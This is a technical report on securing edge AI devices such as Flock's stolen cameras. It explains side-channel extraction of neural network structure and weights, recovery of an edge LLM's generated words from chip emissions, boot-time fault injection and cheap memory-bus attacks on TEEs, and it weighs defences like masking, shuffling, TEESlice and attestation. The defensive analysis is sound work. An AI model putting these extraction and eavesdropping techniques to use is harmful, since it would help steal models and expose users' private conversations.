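In an earlier incident, anyone could watch live video over the internet from at least 60 of Flock's Condor cameras, which can turn and zoom, without a password or physical access to the cameras. 404 Media's *Flock Exposed Its AI-Powered Cameras to the Internet. We Tracked Ourselves* describes a reporter standing at a junction in Bakersfield, California, and watching the scene live on a phone. Castaldo blames a mobile network company for moving a small number of cameras from a private network to the public one, which exposed an interface meant for technicians. Flock has since added a login to that interface.

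Castaldo's defence in that case was that viewers saw nothing they could not have seen by standing under the camera. That is true of any single moment, but someone with an open video stream can record 60 places at once from another country. Viewers also did not have to reach or remove the cameras, so the owner had no missing camera to notice. Physical theft is slower and more visible, and it exposes one camera's footage at a time, but it also gives the thief the storage and software, which a video stream does not.

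### What would have limited the loss

IoT Insider's *Camera hack highlights physical security risks for IoT* (2026) lists several questions that the theft raises. Two of them, about key management and the amount of data kept on devices, have fairly clear answers.

The simplest way to protect the footage is to keep less of it. At 3,300 vehicles a day, a camera that erased everything after an hour would hold pictures of about 140 vehicles on average. It would need to keep pictures it had not yet uploaded for longer, up to a set limit. Deleted files often remain in the memory chip until they are overwritten, so the camera should also encrypt the footage and destroy the key when it deletes the file.

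Better still, the camera could give up the ability to read its own old footage. Public-key encryption uses a pair of keys, one that only locks and one that unlocks. Flock could put the locking key on every camera and keep the unlocking key on its servers. The camera would record a clip, run the detector, choose and crop the frames, and then do the following:

1. Generate a new random key and encrypt the clip with it.
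2. Encrypt that random key with Flock's locking key.
3. Store the encrypted clip and the encrypted key together, and erase the random key from memory.

A thief who copied the storage would get the encrypted clips, the encrypted keys and the locking key, but could not decrypt the footage with them. The camera could still upload a clip days later, because it can send the encrypted file without reading it. However, a technician at the roadside could not play back old clips, and any later processing would have to happen on the server. That seems a minor drawback for a camera that does its detection as the car passes. The other main option is a chip that holds the key and is designed not to release it, which suits data that the camera needs to read again.

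Secure boot only partly protects the footage. It stops a thief from starting the camera with altered software that reads out the files. It does not encrypt anything, so on its own it would not protect a readable key from someone who copies the contents of the memory chip directly. It works best with a chip that releases the key only after the approved software has started.

Newer Android patches would have made it harder for malware to take over the camera, but someone with a copy of the storage could still have read an unencrypted partition. Flock's security alert also mentions encryption of data on its way to the cloud and in the cloud itself. This protects the data from eavesdroppers and from intruders on the servers, but it does not protect files still in the camera. Mounting the camera higher would delay a thief by a few minutes.

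The software is harder to protect than the footage, because the camera has to run it. Encrypting the software's partition with a key held in hardware would have stopped a simple copy. A detector also needs its weights on the device, so the copy probably includes them unless Flock kept them in the part that stayed encrypted. Anyone with the weights could use them to look for ways to hide a plate from the whole fleet, and cancelling the stolen camera's credentials would not prevent that. Flock would have to train a replacement detector without the same weaknesses, test it and install it on every camera.

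## Learning a model from a chip's electromagnetic emissions: the Google Edge TPU experiment

Even if Flock had encrypted its camera's software, the processor would still have had to decrypt the model's weights to use them. A thief could then have tried to learn the model through side channels such as the chip's electromagnetic emissions. Researchers at North Carolina State University used these emissions to work out the structure of neural networks running on Google's Edge TPU, the accelerator that Rech Junior and colleagues had tested in a neutron beam.

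### How emissions depend on the data

A chip represents bits as voltages. Changing a bit moves a small amount of charge, and moving charge produces a magnetic field. Suppose a register, a small storage location inside the processor, holds the number 3 (00000011 in binary). Replacing it with 4 (00000100) changes three bits, so it takes slightly more current than replacing it with 7 (00000111), which changes only one.

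The type of operation matters too. A large convolution keeps many multipliers busy for a long time, and a small layer produces a shorter and weaker pattern. Whole layers are often visible in a single recording. The effect of one weight is far smaller than the noise from the rest of the chip, so an attacker has to combine many recordings. Random noise partly cancels out in an average:

noise left after averaging N recordings = noise in one recording ÷ √N

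If the signal has a strength of 1 and the noise a typical strength of 100, one recording is useless. Averaging 10,000 recordings reduces the noise to 1, and averaging a million reduces it to 0.1, which makes the signal clear.

To find a secret weight, the attacker feeds the network known inputs and compares the emissions with those each possible weight would produce. Suppose the weight is either 3 or 5, the inputs are 1, 2, 3 and 5, and emissions rise with the number of 1s in the binary form of the product. A weight of 3 gives the products 3, 6, 9 and 15, which contain 2, 2, 2 and 4 ones. A weight of 5 gives 5, 10, 15 and 25, which contain 2, 2, 4 and 3 ones. The weight is therefore 3 if the average emissions are strongest for the input 5, and 5 if they are strongest for the input 3.

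### Eighteen networks on an Edge TPU

In *TPUXtract*, Kurian, Dubey and colleagues (2025) assumed an attacker who has physical access to the device while it runs the secret network, and who can feed it inputs and load other networks for comparison. The attacker knows which software framework the device uses but not the network's design or the chip's inner workings, which Google keeps confidential. The comparison networks can run on a second device of the same type, according to NC State's press release, *Researchers Demonstrate New Technique for Stealing AI Models*.

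The researchers removed the fan and heat sink from a Coral development board. A motorized table moved a sensitive probe across the chip to find the strongest signal. An oscilloscope, which records rapidly changing voltages, captured that signal. Another instrument detected a pattern in the emissions and started each recording at the same point in the calculation. The equipment is specialized, but the researchers did not have to open the chip's packaging, so the attack fits profile A3 (possession of a device) rather than A4 (laboratory access).

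The researchers wanted to find the network's structure: the type of each layer and settings such as the number and size of its filters. They listed 5,528 possible configurations for a layer, ran each one on the chip and chose the one whose emissions best matched the start of the secret network's recording. They then kept that first layer and tried every configuration for the second. They worked in order because the size of one layer's output affects the emissions of the next. Two layers require 2 × 5,528 = 11,056 trials with this method, while testing every pair would require about 31 million.

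Each trial needed only one recording. Recovering each layer took about three hours, so a network with 28 layers would take three and a half days, and the largest one tested, with 242 layers, would take a month.

Kurian and colleagues tested 18 networks that classify images, find objects, outline them or estimate people's poses. They recovered 14 without errors, and the average accuracy was 99.91%. The mistakes were small. In MobileNet V2, for example, they estimated one layer had 963 nodes instead of 965.

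The 99.91% is the share of structural settings that the method got right. NC State's description of the result as recreating a stolen model "with 99.91% accuracy" is easy to misread, because the figure does not measure how well a copy would classify images. The experiment did not recover any weights. A network with the right structure but random weights classifies images no better than chance, so a thief would still have to train it or get the weights another way.

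In the main results, the score also depends on the assumption that the attacker correctly guesses which earlier layers feed each point where a network's branches rejoin. The emissions do not directly show these connections. Kurian and colleagues found a way to identify the inputs of layers that add two branches, but it requires setting some of the network's secret weights to zero, which would take a separate attack. It does not work for layers that place two branches side by side. Their list of configurations also includes only filter counts that are powers of two, so an attacker would need a longer list to identify a layer with 24 filters.

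A model's structure alone is often of little use to an attacker, since many products use published designs such as MobileNet. It is more useful as a first step towards recovering the weights.

### Weights from Nvidia's Jetson boards

Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues (2023), in *BarraCUDA*, took that next step on two small Nvidia computers for edge AI. They assumed the attacker already knows the network's structure and has an identical device to practise on.

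The attack works because a chip cannot calculate a whole convolution at once. A filter with nine 8-bit weights has 2^72, or about 5 × 10^21, possible combinations of weights. But the chip adds up the nine products in steps, and each intermediate sum depends on the previous sum and as few as one new weight. The attacker can therefore guess the weights one at a time, which leaves 9 × 256 = 2,304 possibilities to check.

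On the Jetson Nano, the researchers recovered 9,564 parameters from the first two layers of a 16-bit version of the image classifier EfficientNet. This took ten days and up to 20 million recordings. Aligning the recordings took another day or two, because the chip's clock is unsteady and its parallel tasks do not always run in the same order. On the newer Jetson Orin Nano, with 8-bit weights, a day of recording was enough to recover 316 parameters from the first layer.

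Extracting the rest of the network would take far more work. Each 16-bit weight took about six minutes of computation, so a million weights would take more than 11 years on one machine, and EfficientNet has several million. An attacker could divide the work among many machines. Horvath and colleagues judged that a full extraction was beyond their own computing resources but within reach of a well-funded company or state.

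In deeper layers, 8-bit weights are harder to recover because the Orin Nano adds four products in a single step, so the attacker has to guess four weights together. This raises the number of candidates from 256 to about 4.3 billion. Setting three of the four inputs to zero would reduce the number to 256 again. This is easy in the first layer, where the attacker controls the inputs directly, but nobody had shown that it works in practice in deeper layers.

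Nvidia acknowledged the findings and advised users to follow guidelines for preventing physical access, which is difficult for devices such as cameras mounted on poles.

### Fewer recordings, longer distances and private words

Attacks now need fewer recordings. In *Kraken*, Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues (2026) attacked the Orin Nano's Tensor Cores, circuits built for multiplying matrices. These circuits multiply the same weight by 16 inputs at once, so the researchers predicted the combined effect of all 16 instead of treating 15 of them as noise. They also combined several moments from each recording, because a filter uses each weight many times as it slides across an image.

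With these methods they recovered all 288 weights in the first layer of a small test network. For one weight, the correct value ranked first after about 10,000 recordings, whereas the *BarraCUDA* attack needed about 300,000 on average on the same type of board. The test still relied on chosen inputs, most of them zero.

*Kraken* also describes an experiment in which an antenna recorded a desktop graphics card from one metre away, through glass, while the card ran a small language model. The researchers made two million recordings and averaged them in groups of 500, which reduces the noise by a factor of about 22. They assumed they knew seven neighbouring weights and searched for the eighth among 5,106 possible values. In the three parts of the model they tested, the correct value ranked first, fifth and twelfth. They describe this as a proof of concept that is not yet practical, and expect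 a metal shield to stop the leak at that distance.

Emissions can also reveal the text a language model generates. Alhalawani, Acar and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs*, placed a probe under a Raspberry Pi 5 while it ran a model from Meta's Llama family. They trained a classifier on recordings of the emissions for 50 sensitive words, such as "cancer" and "depression", and it identified the words in new recordings with 97.2% accuracy. A second method ranked all 128,256 tokens (words or parts of words) that the model can produce. For words the researchers had not recorded beforehand, the right token was in the top 100 in 67% of cases, which gives an attacker a shortlist rather than the exact word. The researchers could also reconstruct the rough meaning of users' prompts.

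The test conditions made the attack easier than it would be on a real conversation. In the main dataset, every reply consisted of "hello" and one keyword, and the researchers held the processor at a fixed speed. However, an attacker can make the many training recordings on another device beforehand, so even words that a user's device generates only once may be at risk. People often choose a local model to keep their conversations private.

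### Masking and shuffling

Masking splits each secret value into random parts, called shares, so that measuring one share reveals nothing about the secret. With 8-bit numbers, which wrap round at 256, a device could store the weight 64 as 200 and 120, because 200 + 120 = 320 and 320 − 256 = 64. The next time, it could use 17 and 47. To multiply the weight by 3, the device multiplies each share separately. With the first pair, the results are 600 and 360, which add up to 960 and wrap round to 192, the same as 64 × 3.

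Replacing negative numbers with zero is harder and needs special circuits, because the sign depends on both shares and the chip must determine it without combining them. *BoMaNet* (2020) describes the first accelerator that masks an entire network, including such steps.

*Guarding Machine Learning Hardware Against Physical Side-Channel Attacks* (2021) reports that masked designs have an area-delay overhead of 4.7 to 5.4 times, which is the increase in circuit area multiplied by the increase in running time. Few makers of cheap cameras would accept that overhead for the whole network. According to a survey cited by Tsiatsikas and colleagues, masking is computationally infeasible for microcontrollers.

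In the same tests, the masked design resisted first-order attacks, which examine one moment at a time, across millions of power recordings. An attacker can also combine measurements from the moments when the chip handles each share. *MaskedNet* (2019) describes such an attack on an earlier masked design. The attack succeeded with fewer than 40,000 recordings, although the test board had unusually little noise.

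Shuffling adds less overhead. The device performs the same calculations in a different random order each time. If a layer has 100 multiplications, each one happens at a given moment in only about one run in 100. The average signal at that moment falls to a hundredth, so the attacker needs about 10,000 (100²) times as many recordings. Adding up the emissions from all 100 moments reduces this to about 100 times, because the sum always includes the right multiplication along with the noise from the other 99.

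The shuffle can leak its own order. The Fisher–Yates algorithm, a common way to shuffle, goes through a list and swaps each item with a randomly chosen one. To choose that item, the program divides a random number by the number of choices and uses the remainder. *BlackJack* (2023) describes how the software division leaks information about its result. An attacker who learns the order can rearrange the recordings and continue the attack as if the device had not shuffled anything.

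*BlackJack* moves the shuffle into a dedicated circuit, which adds 2.46% to the chip's area, 3.28% to its power use and 0.56% to the running time. *Make Shuffling Great Again* (Puškáč, Benovič and colleagues, 2025) keeps the shuffle in software but masks the division. This version withstood a correlation attack on an Arm Cortex-M4 microcontroller.

Neither approach works on an existing Edge TPU, because it calculates in parallel and does not accept new instructions. In *No TPU Left Behind*, Kurian, Dubey and colleagues (2025) instead trained several versions of each layer that work in any combination. For each input, the device randomly selects one version of each layer. With three versions of each of ten layers, there are 3^10 = 59,049 combinations.

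Accuracy changed by less than 1%, and the leakage fell below the usual detection threshold in most but not all of a network. The chip has to run every version of a convolutional layer and discard the unneeded results, so the model's size and running time grow with the number of versions. Staying below the threshold also does not guarantee protection, because an attacker who collects more recordings can detect smaller differences.

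### Swapping and scaling neurons

Oesch and colleagues discuss a way to change a network's weights without changing its answers. Suppose two neurons in a hidden layer produce the values 3 and 1, and the next layer multiplies them by 2 and 5:

3 × 2 + 1 × 5 = 11

The device can swap the neurons, as long as it also swaps their output weights. The hidden values become (1, 3) and the weights (5, 2). It can then double the first hidden value and halve the second, and make the opposite changes to the output weights. The hidden values are now (2, 1.5) and the weights (2.5, 4):

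2 × 2.5 + 1.5 × 4 = 11

The device scales a hidden value by scaling the weights and the constant that produce it. The factors have to be positive because this kind of network replaces negative values with zero. Doubling 3 gives 6, which the next layer can halve, but multiplying 3 by −1 gives −3, which becomes 0, and the next layer cannot recover the 3 from that.

If the device chooses a new order and new factors for every input, an attacker who averages a million recordings mixes a million different sets of numbers. Changing them only at start-up protects much less, because the attacker can make many recordings before the next restart. A 2024 NXP patent application already described both periodic changes and changes at every inference. Oesch and colleagues leave open whether the method makes extraction harder than shuffling and masking already do.

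The method hides less than masking does. Positive values stay positive and zeros stay zero, so the pattern of active neurons is still visible apart from its order. The contributions to the sum also change only in order, from 6 and 5 to 5 and 6, so someone who can measure these products learns the same two numbers. In a deep network, the device can disguise them by scaling the next layer's values too, but the final outputs have to stay the same.

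An attacker who queries the device gets exactly the same answers as before, and a misleading image fools the model just as well. Anyone who copies one complete set of transformed weights has a working model and does not need the originals.

Scaling neurons can also cause errors in low-precision arithmetic. If the device could store only whole-number weights, the 2.5 would round to 2 and the sum would be 10 instead of 11. Some networks also cap hidden values at 6, as parts of MobileNet do. Doubling a value of 4 would then give 6 instead of 8, and halving it later would give 3 instead of 4. Swapping neurons without scaling them avoids both problems but leaves each weight's value unchanged. Scaling or swapping neurons would also change the cryptographic hash of the weights, so a simple integrity check would fail every time.

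### When the attack is worth its cost

An attacker who can read the complete model from storage has no reason to record the chip for ten days to get 9,564 weights. Copying the file yields the structure and every weight exactly, with much cheaper equipment. Masking or shuffling therefore adds almost no protection if the owner leaves the file unencrypted.

Querying the model is often the next easiest option. An online service can limit the number of queries or make its answers less precise, as *Kraken* points out, but a camera has to keep up with its video. A camera that processes 30 images a second can give a thief about 2.6 million answers a day for training an imitation. The imitation will make some different mistakes, but it may be good enough for a rival product or for finding images that mislead the original.

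Measuring emissions makes more sense if the storage is encrypted and the attacker needs the exact weights, or if only a few weights are secret. Developers often adapt a public model by training a small set of additional weights, and *Kraken* notes that an attacker would then need to recover only those.

Eavesdropping on a language model is different from copying it, because the model may be public and the text it processes may never be saved to a file. But the attacker has to place a probe close to the processor without the user noticing, and someone who can do that may find it easier to hide a camera facing the screen.

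An attacker who wants the weights may do better to target the key that decrypts them. AES-128, a common form of encryption, uses a 16-byte key. The attacker can test guesses for one byte at a time, using the same kind of correlation as for weights, so there are 16 × 256 = 4,096 candidates to check. The key decrypts the whole model, including the deep layers that were too difficult for *BarraCUDA*. Researchers have studied such attacks on smartcards since the 1990s, so a good security chip may already resist them, but a cheap processor may not. For most makers, it makes sense to encrypt the model first, then protect the circuit that decrypts it, and only then consider masking the network.

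## Protected processing when the attacker holds the device

If a device's main operating system decrypts the model, anyone who takes over that system can copy the decrypted model. A trusted execution environment (TEE) provides a separate place to decrypt it. According to *DarkneTZ* (Mo, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2020), Arm's TrustZone is the most widely used TEE in edge devices.

### Two worlds on one processor

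TrustZone lets a processor switch between two states, the Normal World and the Secure World. The Normal World runs Android or Linux and ordinary apps. The Secure World runs a few trusted applications on a separate small operating system, such as the open-source OP-TEE. Each memory request carries an extra bit that shows which world sent it, and the hardware blocks the Normal World from addresses that belong to the Secure World, so an attacker who controls Android (profile A2) still cannot read them. The Secure World also protects the keys that decrypt the model.

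The protected memory is small. *ShadowNet* (2020) gives 32 megabytes as an example of how much OP-TEE reserves, and the board that Mo and colleagues used had about 15 megabytes for the trusted application. On that board, ResNet-18's 8-bit weights would take up 12 megabytes, leaving about 3 megabytes for the program and its intermediate results. The 32-bit version, at 47 megabytes, would not fit. Microcontrollers have only tens of kilobytes of secure memory, according to *Verifiable and Confidential DNN Inference on Low-End Edge Devices* (2026).

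A maker could reserve more secure memory, but other apps would lose it. In *TZ-LLM*, Wang, Shi and colleagues write that keeping a language model's weights in a phone's secure memory makes inference fast but ties up a lot of memory. Moving more software into the Secure World also adds code that may contain flaws. *An Early Experience with Confidential Computing Architecture for On-Device Model Protection* (2025) warns that current versions of TrustZone have critical vulnerabilities, and that a malicious program inside the Secure World can endanger the others there. The paper examines a newer Arm design that gives each protected program its own isolated area.

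Using an accelerator makes the weights harder to protect, because it usually reads them from memory itself, under the control of a driver in the Normal World. It cannot reach weights in secure memory, but if the device moves them to ordinary memory, the operating system can read them too. Mo and colleagues suggest giving the Secure World control of the accelerator through a protected connection, though their prototype ran only on the main processor.

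Protected processing is slow without an accelerator. *No Privacy Left Outside* (Zhang, Gong and colleagues, 2023) cites a slowdown of up to 50 times for running a whole model inside a TEE. Using memory better can recover some of the lost speed. *Memory-Efficient Deep Learning Inference in Trusted Execution Environments* (Truong, Gallagher and colleagues, 2021) reports that an unmodified model took up to 26 times as long inside SGX, Intel's TEE. Splitting up the large layers and compressing the weights reduced this to between 1.09 and 2 times, but these changes cannot make up for the missing accelerator.

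Data centres now have a simpler option because some of Nvidia's large GPUs can work inside the protected area. *From Models to Services* (2026) puts the overhead on the Hopper generation below 7% for most language-model queries. Designers of edge devices have mostly had to split the model instead.

### Hiding the last layers

DarkneTZ, a system by Mo and colleagues, runs a network's early layers in the Normal World and its last layers in the Secure World. The device stores the protected layers encrypted, and only the trusted application has the key. For each image, the Normal World runs the early layers and passes the intermediate result through shared memory to the trusted application, which runs the remaining layers and returns the answer.

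Mo and colleagues aimed to stop membership inference, in which an attacker works out whether a particular record was in the training data. With a medical model, this could reveal that someone had been a patient. The last layers reveal the most about individual records, so they protected those first. For AlexNet, an older image classifier, the attack's precision fell from 84.7% to 51.1%, where guessing would give 50%. Protecting the first layers instead made no significant difference.

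Running only the last layer inside the trusted application added about 3% to the processor time for inference, but running as many layers there as would fit made a single inference take up to ten times as long. Starting the application and reserving its memory took most of the extra time, so a camera that keeps the application loaded would avoid that part of the delay on later images.

### An attacker who knows the public model

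Zhang and colleagues tested how DarkneTZ and four other ways of splitting a model hold up against a better-informed attacker. The developer starts with a public model and trains it further on private data. The attacker downloads the original public model, replaces its layers with the ones exposed on the device, and trains the result on a small number of answers from the device. The attacker then has to learn only the hidden part, for which the public model provides a good starting point.

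An attacker who could read every weight of a ResNet-18 model had a copy that was 81.6% accurate on a test with 100 classes. The copy's accuracy fell to 70.1% when the TEE hid the last layer, as in DarkneTZ, and to 15.4% when the TEE hid the whole model. Membership inference was 81.1% accurate against DarkneTZ, close to the 82.8% against the unprotected model. Mo and colleagues' result was correct for the attack they tried, but their attacker did not rebuild the missing layer first.

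The other designs did little better. On average, copies of the partly protected models were 3.8 to 4.3 times as accurate as copies of fully protected ones. ShadowNet keeps some steps in the TEE and disguises the weights it sends outside, but Zhang and colleagues recovered 95% of the disguised weights using the public model.

Moving more layers into the TEE improves protection, but nobody can tell in advance how many are enough. To be as well protected as it would be entirely inside the TEE, AlexNet needed 39% of its computation there for one dataset and all of it for another.

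Zhang and colleagues' own design, TEESlice, separates the public and private parts before training. It leaves the public model unchanged and adds small private layers, called slices, and only these learn from the private data. During training, the software removes the least useful slices as long as accuracy stays within 1% of the target. The finished slices run inside the TEE, while the accelerator handles most of the public model's computation. An attacker who reads the weights outside the TEE gets the public model, which anyone can download.

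On average, about 5% of the computation stayed inside the trusted execution environment (TEE). The attacker's copy of ResNet-18 fell to 10.9% accuracy, and across all the tests the copies were 1.23 times as accurate as copies of fully protected models. The protected model lost little accuracy on average, although ResNet-18 dropped from 79.9% to 76.8% on the 100-class test.

Zhang and colleagues measured speed on a desktop computer with SGX and a graphics card. ResNet-18 processed 289 images a second without protection, 8 with everything inside the TEE, and between 47 and 65 with TEESlice. TEESlice would therefore be fast enough for a camera that takes 30 images a second, if the camera had similar hardware. *TEESlice* (2024), a later version of the work, reports that 40% of the time went on the slices, 36% on moving data between the TEE and the graphics card, and 21% on other steps inside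 the TEE. The graphics card's calculations took about 3%, so a faster accelerator would barely reduce the total time.

TEESlice suits developers who adapt a public model, but a company that trains a network from scratch has no public part to leave outside the protected hardware. Zhang and colleagues excluded side-channel attacks from their tests. Under TEESlice, as under full protection, an attacker can still use the model's answers to imitate it. With up to 30,000 queries, they found no significant difference between the two.

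### Checking an accelerator's work

*Slalom* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2018) sends a network's multiplications to a fast but untrusted processor and checks the results. It can hide the input from that processor, but not the weights.

A small layer with two inputs and two outputs shows how this works. Suppose it computes

first output = 3a + 2b

second output = a + 5b

and the input is a = 4, b = 1. The correct outputs are 14 and 9.

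To hide the input, the TEE adds random numbers to it, say 10 and 20, and sends the accelerator the sums, 14 and 21. The accelerator returns 84 and 119. The TEE has already calculated the results for the random numbers alone, 70 and 110, so it subtracts these and gets 14 and 9. The numbers sent to the accelerator don't reveal the original input, but the accelerator needs the weights 3, 2, 1 and 5 to do the calculation.

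To check the answer, the TEE chooses two secret numbers, say 7 and 3, and combines the weights with them in advance:

7 × (3a + 2b) + 3 × (a + 5b) = 24a + 29b

For this input, 24 × 4 + 29 × 1 = 125. The returned outputs give 7 × 14 + 3 × 9 = 125, so they pass. If the accelerator had returned 14 and 10, the sum would have been 128 and the TEE would have rejected the answer. The check saves no work on a layer this small, but with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs it takes about 2,000 multiplications instead of a million. Wrong outputs could pass only by chance, and Slalom makes this unlikely by using numbers up to about 16 million.

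Slalom was 6 to 20 times as fast as running everything inside SGX when it only checked the results, and 4 to 11 times as fast when it also hid the inputs. Tramèr and Boneh designed it for cloud servers, where the server's owner often owns the model too and has no need to hide it. TEESlice uses both of Slalom's techniques, and the weights it exposes do no harm because they are public.

Slalom would be poorly suited to a video camera. It can use each set of random numbers only once and must prepare them in advance, which works best when requests arrive at irregular intervals rather than in a steady stream. For VGG16, a large image classifier, it also moves more than 50 megabytes between the TEE and the accelerator for every image, or more than 1.5 gigabytes a second at 30 images a second.

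| Design | What runs outside the TEE | What stays secret | Reported speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole model inside | Nothing | All the weights | Up to 50 times slower than outside |
| DarkneTZ | All layers except the last ones | The weights of the last layers | About 3% more processor time with one layer inside |
| TEESlice | Most of a public model | All the weights trained on private data | 6 to 47 times as fast as the whole model inside |
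| Slalom | All the multiplications | The input, if the designer chooses, but no weights | 4 to 20 times as fast as the whole model inside |

Newer designs are meant to shrink the secret part further. *SoK* (2026), a survey of AI on mobile devices, describes one called TSQP, which runs the 8-bit calculations outside the protected area and keeps the scales that convert the results between number ranges inside it. What happened with ShadowNet is a reason to test such designs against attackers who have the public model.

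Small models can avoid the split. *Protecting CPU AI On Edge TEEs* (2026) describes onnx2c, a compiler that turns an ONNX file into plain C code needing only a standard mathematics library. This makes the model easier to fit into a TEE such as OP-TEE, which offers programs few of the usual services. The compiler supports only about half of ONNX's operators, so many models would need changes first.

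All these designs assume that the TEE itself holds, and an attacker who has the device can test that assumption.

### Faults at start-up

A TEE depends on secure boot, because whoever chooses the software that starts in the Secure World can use its keys. A voltage fault during the signature check can make the processor continue booting when it should stop, even if the cryptography is flawless. The first boot code is usually permanent, so the maker may be unable to correct it with an update.

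Most attempts fail, but a thief can restart a stolen device as often as necessary. If one attempt in 10,000 succeeds and each takes two seconds, the average wait is about five and a half hours. A designer can make the chip check the signature twice, at unpredictable moments. If both faults had to succeed independently, the average wait would rise to more than six years, though real faults are not fully independent. A sensor that detects the voltage drop would add protection.

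Attackers have also caused such faults without touching the device. Oesch and colleagues cite CLKSCREW, which broke TrustZone, and Plundervolt, which broke SGX. Both attacks abused a processor's power-saving controls. They are older attacks shown on particular chips, and a current chip may resist them. Oesch and colleagues conclude that anyone who claims a TEE resists capture should state which physical attacks they tested, which they prevented and which they left out.

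### Two cheap attacks on server memory

In 2025, researchers broke the trusted execution environments (TEEs) in current server processors by placing a small circuit board between the processor and its memory. Servers need far more protected memory than fits on a chip, so they encrypt data before sending it to separate memory modules. An attacker on the connection should see only scrambled data.

In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues recorded this traffic on Intel and AMD servers with DDR5, the newer type of memory. The encryption is deterministic, so the same data at the same address always looks the same once encrypted. An attacker can therefore recognize when an earlier value returns to an address, without decrypting it. If a program stores only "yes" or "no" there, the attacker has to learn just two patterns. Chuang and colleagues used this weakness to recover secret keys, including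 one that let them forge attestations.

The researchers' equipment cost less than $1,000, much of it second-hand, whereas earlier research had estimated about $170,000 for such a setup. The result applied to nearly all server TEEs then on sale. The researchers also passed Nvidia's check for protected GPUs while running AI workloads with no protection.

Battering RAM, from KU Leuven in Belgium and the University of Birmingham, used a board that cost less than €50. Unlike TEE.fail's board, which only monitors signals, this one alters them so that a request for one memory location reaches another, which lets the attacker read and change protected data. The attack worked on Intel and AMD servers with older DDR4 memory. A predecessor, BadRAM, broke AMD's protection with about $10 of equipment, according to SecurityWeek, and the chipmakers fixed that problem in software. The KU Leuven researchers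 say Battering RAM is hard to fix because the weakness is in the hardware, and that it leaves no trace.

Neither experiment involved an edge device or an AI model's weights. The listening attack works best on data with few possible values. Intel's encryption works on 16-byte blocks, each of which can hold sixteen 8-bit weights. Those weights have 2^128 possible combinations, too many for an attacker to learn a pattern for each, so the decryption key would again be the easier target.

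The boards would not fit most cameras or phones, because a server's memory modules plug into sockets, while small devices often have memory chips soldered to the circuit board or stacked on the processor. Reaching the memory connections in a small device takes more skill and may damage it.

An edge device may have fewer protections to defeat, though. TrustZone controls which software can access a memory address, but it does not itself encrypt the contents of the memory chip. Unless the manufacturer adds encryption, an attacker who can tap the connection to that chip can read the protected layers. Accelerators have the same weakness because they typically keep weights in separate, untrusted memory, as *Efficient Scheduling Exploration for Secure DNN Accelerators* (2026) points out. The low price of the server attacks is therefore a concern for edge devices, even though the methods do not transfer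 directly.

### Is physical attack "out of scope"?

The chipmakers do not dispute the results. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) announces no fixes, because AMD's stated threat model excludes physical attacks. Intel (2025) took the same position on Battering RAM and declined to list the attack as a vulnerability. It cited its own 2021 publication, which says that this form of memory encryption gives limited secrecy against someone with physical access and does not detect tampering. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) leaves that position unchanged.

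This is a fair engineering decision in a guarded data centre. An attacker has to get past locks, cameras and staff, then open a particular server and install a board unnoticed. The operator can also record who enters the room. Stronger encryption would slow every customer's work to stop an attack that physical security already makes difficult.

Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) explains that a TEE can keep a cloud provider from seeing what its own machines compute. But the provider's technicians have the easiest physical access to those machines, and KU Leuven names maintenance staff and government surveillance as possible routes for a physical attack. Customers therefore still have to trust the provider to guard the hardware, although this is much better than having to trust every administrator with a password.

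Chuang and colleagues found a wider gap in some blockchain networks, where anyone can join with a home server that passes attestation. The person the TEE is meant to keep out may then own the server and have unlimited time to open it.

An edge camera is in much the same position. Physical access is an ordinary risk for a camera on a public pole, as the thefts of Flock's cameras showed, and a customer who buys a device can keep it on a workbench for years. If 10,000 cameras run the same model, a thief who extracts it with a $1,000 setup spends ten cents per affected camera.

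A camera maker can be wrong to rely on a chip for protection against physical attacks even if the chipmaker was right to exclude them. Intel tells customers to understand the physical protection of the platforms they trust. A camera maker that advertises a TEE as protection against theft is making a claim that the TEE's supplier may have expressly declined to make. The camera maker needs its own evidence, such as a laboratory's certification that the chip resists tampering.

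### Changes since the attacks

Intel recommends an integrity mode that can help against attacks like Battering RAM. At the time of the announcement, it was available on Intel's two latest server generations. The mode checks whether data from memory is genuine, so a redirected request should fail. It does not hide the repeated patterns that Chuang and colleagues' TEE.fail attack relies on, and that attack worked on one of those generations. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel told them no software update can change the encryption in its current processors.

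Some operators have changed their procedures instead. Chuang and colleagues describe services that check whether a processor is in a secure cloud building, and others that accept only listed processors. These measures make sense for servers, but a camera on a pole would always fail the location check, and a list of approved cameras would stop being enough once someone stole a listed one.

Better memory encryption may be more practical at the edge than in a data centre. According to Chuang and colleagues, an earlier version of SGX for personal computers did not have the deterministic weakness, but it supported only up to 512 megabytes. Intel gave up that protection to support a terabyte on servers. Most AI models that run on cameras need far less than 512 megabytes, so the limit would hardly matter there.

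Detecting tampering takes time because the chip has to check a short tag stored with each block of data whenever it reads that block. Neural networks often read small overlapping areas that do not line up with those blocks. *Efficient Scheduling Exploration* gives an example in which the next layer needs a square of 25 numbers covered by four tags, all of which the chip has to check. The paper looks for ways to arrange a network's calculations so that an accelerator with protected memory spends less time on these checks.

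## Checking a distant device before trusting it: remote attestation

A maker can keep the key to an encrypted model off a camera until the camera has shown, through remote attestation, what software it is running. A thief who copies the storage of a switched-off camera then gets only the encrypted model. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, sets out a general design for remote attestation. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards, published it as RFC 9334. The design defines roles and messages but no particular protocol, so two products can both follow it and still be unable to communicate.

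### The roles

The device being checked is the attester. It produces evidence, which is a set of claims about its hardware and software, normally signed by the device. A verifier compares the evidence with reference values, the measurements it expects from approved software. The verifier then sends an attestation result to the relying party, which decides what to allow. An endorser, typically the manufacturer, vouches that the device can reliably measure its software and sign the claims.

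Separating the verifier from the relying party saves work because a service that holds model keys needs to process only the verifier's results, while the verifier handles the details of each chip. One company can fill several roles. For example, a camera maker might run the verifier and the key service on one server.

Birkholz and colleagues describe protecting a machine-learning model as one use of remote attestation. In their example, a manufacturer wants to hide the model from attackers, possibly including the customer who bought the device.

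### A camera asks for its key

Suppose a camera stores its detector in encrypted form and has just restarted after a power cut. The exchange could run as follows:

1. The camera asks the maker's key service for the model key.
2. The service obtains a new random number, called a nonce, from the verifier and passes it to the camera.
3. The camera's protected area generates a temporary pair of encryption keys, one that locks and one that unlocks. With its attestation key, it signs the nonce, the measurements of its software and the temporary locking key.
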